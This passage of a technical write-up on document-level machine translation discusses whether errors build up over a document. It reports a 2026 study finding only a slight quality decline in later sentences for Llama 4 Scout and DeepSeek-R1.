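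*Addressing the Length Bias Problem in Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2023) ran into this problem before *Doc2FRC* did. It tried decoding with a sliding window, found no further gain in quality, and attributed this to accumulated errors.

### Later sentences in a document

If errors accumulate, later sentences should be worse than earlier ones even in translations that never break down. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in both NLLB and TowerBase.

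The decline is much smaller in recent large models. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (March 2026), Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden examined Wikipedia texts that Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 had translated from English into French, a whole document at a time. They counted the tokens each model had processed before reaching each sentence. To allow for sentences that are hard to translate, they compared the model's score with the average score of four systems that translate one sentence at a time.

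Later sentences were slightly worse, and the effect was statistically significant. The rank correlation between position and quality, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect decline, was about −0.03 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Llama 4 Scout with its standard prompt. At −0.04, the later of two randomly chosen sentences has the lower score about 52% of the time. Llama 4 Scout's average COMET score was nearly the same for whole documents (0.895) as for single segments with a little context (0.898).

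Marmonier and colleagues conclude that position no longer limits document translation in current long-context models. Their texts are a mild test of that claim because they are short, with about 6,200 sentences across 203 articles, or roughly 30 per article. The two models, with 109 billion and 671 billion parameters, are also far larger than the 7B translators that broke down on TED talks.
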